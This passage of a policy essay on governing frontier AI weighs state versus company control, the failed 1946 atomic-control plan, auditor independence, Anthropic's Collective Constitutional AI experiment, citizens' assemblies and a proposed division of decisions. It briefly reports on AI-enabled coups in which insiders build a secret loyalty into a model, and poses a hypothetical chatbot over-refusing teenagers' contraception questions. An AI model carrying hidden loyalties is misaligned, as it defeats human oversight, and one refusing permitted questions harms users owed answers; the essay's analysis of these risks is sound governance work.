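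A single state project would face no pressure from shareholders or domestic competitors. It would also put the most capable AI in the hands of people who already command the police and the army. Amodei's worry that AI could replace soldiers who might refuse orders applies here too. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several routes to a takeover. Leaders could have systems built to obey only them, insiders could build a secret loyalty into a model, or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would have comparable systems to help them detect or resist the plot.

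On this view, state control is more dangerous than competition because its worst outcome is harder to reverse. Voters can punish a government that regulates badly, but not one that no longer needs their cooperation to stay in power. But competition protects people from tyranny only if the companies are independent of the state. The US Defense Department's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude suggests that a government may be able to command a company's AI without owning it. Competition also makes it more likely that a careless developer will release something harmful.

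A state project could therefore be better or worse than several companies, depending on which danger is greater and how the state divides its power. A legislature could let one agency build the models and another license them, and give courts and opposition parties access to the same systems as the president. These precautions would matter most in a secret military project, where they would also be hardest to maintain.

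### The failed plan for atomic energy

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous new technology under international control. In March 1946, American advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or run every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. They thought inspection alone would fail, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Under their proposal, only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so inspectors who found one run by anyone else would know immediately that it was illegal.

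In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. No country could veto the punishment of violators under the plan, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

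Each side refused to take the first step, since it would be defenceless if the other cheated. Governments negotiating over AI would face the same difficulty, as well as the problem of many members holding a veto. Their task would be easier in one respect, because the 1946 plan required the United States to surrender a weapon that only it possessed, whereas an agreement about future AI could commit every country not to train a model that none of them has yet.

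The comparison with atomic energy fails in other respects. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because training a frontier model takes many of them, but most chips do harmless work. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, while a bomb always needs a certain amount of fissile material. A thief can copy a trained model in hours. In 1946 one government owned atomic technology, whereas several companies now sell AI to millions of customers. The destruction of Hiroshima had also shown the danger of atomic weapons, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

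After the failure, governments took less ambitious measures, such as founding the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, whose inspectors check plants that countries continue to own. AI has nothing comparable. Christoph mentions an international network that is developing shared methods for testing advanced models. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Shared methods could help governments trust each other's test results, which they would need to do before agreeing on any limit.

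### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Independent experts can judge a model faster than an international conference can, and Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted them more than twice as often as they trusted the federal government. But expertise doesn't give them the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, so they work best as advisers to a public body that sets the standard. Under the AI Act, for example, a panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can formally alert the office to a danger, which allows the office to test the model.

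Audits are another way to use experts, and lawmakers in California and Illinois have both considered requiring them. An audit law has to set the standard that companies are audited against. If the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily. The law also has to give the auditor access to the evidence and specify who sees the results.

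Who hires and pays the auditor may matter most. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

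The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model is deceptive, and a second inspector can't easily determine whether the first judged a model correctly. Still, the old system in Gujarat resembles the pledges of September 2026, under which OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

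A regulator could copy the reform by charging every frontier developer a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list. The auditors would send their findings to both the regulator and the company, and the company couldn't replace an auditor it disliked. The list would be short at first. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and those few may want to work for the companies later, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

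### Public input into Claude's training

Citizens can influence AI more directly by helping to write the rules for a model. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, or constitution. It worked as follows:

1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.
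2. On an online platform called Polis, participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The software sorted participants into groups who tended to vote alike.
4. The organisers removed irrelevant and repeated statements, and kept those that had support in every group.
5. They merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers, beginning "Choose the response that".
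6. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles. An AI system then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and further training rewarded the model for giving answers of the preferred kind.

Anthropic also trained a similar model on the constitution its own staff had written, so that it could compare the two.

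The fourth step gives minorities more influence than an ordinary vote would. For each group, Polis calculates (A + 1)/(N + 2), where A is the number of people who agree with a statement and N is the number who voted on it. It then multiplies the groups' results together. Suppose 300 people vote in one group and 100 in another. A statement supported by 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one has 79% support overall but scores only 0.29. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall.

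About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group. The experiment later led to a small change in a commercial model, Claude 3, when Anthropic added a principle on disability from the public constitution to the one it used for that model.

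Anthropic's public consultation gave the participants no power, because Anthropic decided which results to use. The company also sampled people from only one country, although people elsewhere would use the model or live with its effects. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues more broadly that companies tend to consult people on narrow questions and leave out questions that threaten their commercial aims.

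### Grants, assemblies and votes by users

In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in public participation, under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tested ways for people to deliberate about a model's behaviour, including video discussions and systems for finding agreement between opponents. Some teams found that participants changed their minds often, and that people with little internet access were hard to recruit. OpenAI had no obligation to follow any of the results. In August 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their judgements with its own written rules. It changed some of the rules as a result, but again chose which changes to make.

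A citizens' assembly has more influence when its advice leads to a decision by parliament or voters. Organisers choose the members by lot, and the members question experts and debate before they vote. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed. An assembly on AI could have a similar effect if a government promised to put its recommendations to a vote in parliament or a referendum. The assembly would be too slow to judge each new model, but it could settle a lasting question, such as whether the law should allow anyone to build AI that its makers can't control.

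Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes in an opinion piece for VentureBeat that users hold binding votes on a company's central rules. He argues that people in one-off consultations have too little at stake to learn about the issues. Under his proposal, votes would be tied to tokens that users could also spend on computing time or lend to experts, who would vote on their behalf and explain why. This would take real power from companies, but heavy users might get the most votes and people who have never used the product would get none. The proposal suits questions about what a chatbot may say to its users much better than questions about dangers to everyone.

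### Participation and the right to object

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes giving the public a larger part in AI decisions. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he accepts that democracy matters but makes five objections to having more people take part in more decisions:

- Most decisions about AI don't create a need for the kind of legitimacy that public participation provides.
- Legislatures, courts and agencies already govern much of what AI does, so new forums would duplicate their work.
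- Participation takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others.
- A popular process can have moral blind spots of its own.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it. A hiring system that discriminates against women, for example, would still be unfair if most people had approved it.

Himmelreich's objections are persuasive for everyday AI. Few people want to attend a meeting about the software that sorts their post, and a court can deal with an unfair hiring system. The objections are weaker for frontier models. A release that might endanger millions of people does raise a question of legitimacy, and a new forum duplicates nothing if the legislature hasn't acted. Himmelreich would improve the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions instead of expanding public participation. The two can be combined, for instance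 by requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and answer an assembly's questions.

Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge companies' decisions as well as contribute to them. They adapt an idea from Pettit, who thinks citizens need not only a vote but also ways to contest what a government does, such as courts and ombudsmen. Cohen and Suzor say such challenges depend on people being able to organise, on a separation of powers, and on information that doesn't come from the company.

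Suppose a chatbot starts refusing to answer teenagers' questions about contraception. One teenager can do little, but an association of school nurses could collect examples. It would need independent test results to show that the refusals are common, and a body outside the company to hear its complaint. If any of these is missing, the company can ignore the nurses. The right to object also takes no time for most people, since they need to act only when something goes wrong, which partly answers Himmelreich's worry about time.

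The EU has created some of these conditions. People can use an official tool to report suspected violations of the AI Act, and AI company employees can do so confidentially, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But the EU shelved a plan that would have made it easier to hold developers liable for harm. Even with such a law, people could usually object only after a company had acted. Their objections could still get a bad refusal rule changed, but could not reverse the publication of a model's weights.

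### What arrangements people prefer

Surveys mostly ask whom people trust, but people might accept a decision by someone they don't trust if they like the rest of the arrangement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare.

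| Feature | Options | Average effect on the chance of being chosen | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety or technological innovation | 12 points in favour of safety | Weaker in India, and possibly due to chance in China |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities or technology firms | About 3 points in favour of government | Brazilians slightly preferred firms; Indians and South Africans had no clear preference |
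| Level | International or national | About 3 points in favour of international rules | Chinese people preferred national rules; Americans had no clear preference |

People cared much more about the aim of the rules than about who wrote them. If the average effects are simply added together, people would choose international safety rules written by governments about 59% of the time, national safety rules written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and international rules written by governments to promote innovation only about 47% of the time. Every option had an average rating above the middle of the scale, so few arrangements seem unacceptable to most people.

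The preference for government is not very robust. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people considered than in the first, where, by a rough calculation, it was below 1 point. People showed no clear preference between governments and firms in the workplace questions. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured government by almost 9 points more than people with none of these advantages, a gap much larger than the average preference. Officials and academics who assume that everyone wants the state in charge may be generalising from people like themselves.

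People who trusted technology firms were more open to rules written by firms, but even they slightly preferred rules written by government. Trust in the firms was not clearly related to support for regulation in general, which fits the American polls on independent safety standards.

About 39% of the experiment's participants failed a demanding attention check, though the results were similar without them. Participants also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, whatever it contained. This didn't bias the results, because the features appeared equally often in both positions. But the order of the proposals made about as much difference as the choice between safety and innovation, which suggests that many people had no strong opinion.

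Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation, private rules and national control, fits public preferences worst. Their results support this mainly for the emphasis on innovation, and less for private rules and national control. They tested no proposals in which independent experts, courts or citizens' assemblies wrote the rules, and they asked about uses of AI, not about who should approve a frontier model. Researchers could repeat the experiment with those options and with decisions such as whether to publish a model's weights.

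### Dividing the decisions

Since nobody does well on all four questions, it makes sense to divide the work. The table shows one way to do this for the five recurring decisions about frontier models. Public bodies would have more power where a mistake would be grave or permanent, and companies would be free to decide where customers can go elsewhere.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
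|---|---|---|
| What to train | The company, with a regulator's approval for the largest or most dangerous projects | Other governments, through agreed limits and inspections of data centres |
| What the model will refuse | The legislature for grave dangers, such as help with biological weapons; the company for the rest | Citizens' panels on disputed values, and an independent body for complaints |
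| Who gets access | The company for a hosted model; the regulator for publishing dangerous weights | Courts, if the company or regulator excludes people unfairly |
| When to release | The regulator for models that might do grave harm; the company for all others | Auditors whom the regulator assigns |
| When to stop | The company or the regulator, immediately but temporarily | A court, which decides whether the stop should last |

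A regulator that approves releases needs a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model is hosted, the company could go ahead, since the regulator can still order it to withdraw the model later. Publishing weights should require a decision even after the deadline, because otherwise an understaffed agency could allow a permanent mistake by doing nothing.

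It is safe to let several bodies each pause a model for two weeks, because a mistaken pause of that length does limited harm. But a body that could renew its pause indefinitely would have a veto, so a longer pause should require a court's approval.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests how much such an arrangement could achieve. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs two weeks beforehand. If the law had required them to tell a regulator within a day, the regulator could have stopped the test in time. But it might instead have accepted the staff's advice that stopping was unnecessary. It probably would have if it only read the company's reports, but would have had a better chance of seeing the danger if it had its own engineers.

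Because most of the leading developers are American, the arrangement would also leave people in other countries dependent on an American regulator. Their governments could ask for the regulator's test results and a chance to object before it approved a dangerous release. This would give them less power than a vote, but it would be easier to negotiate than an international authority and wouldn't give every country a veto.
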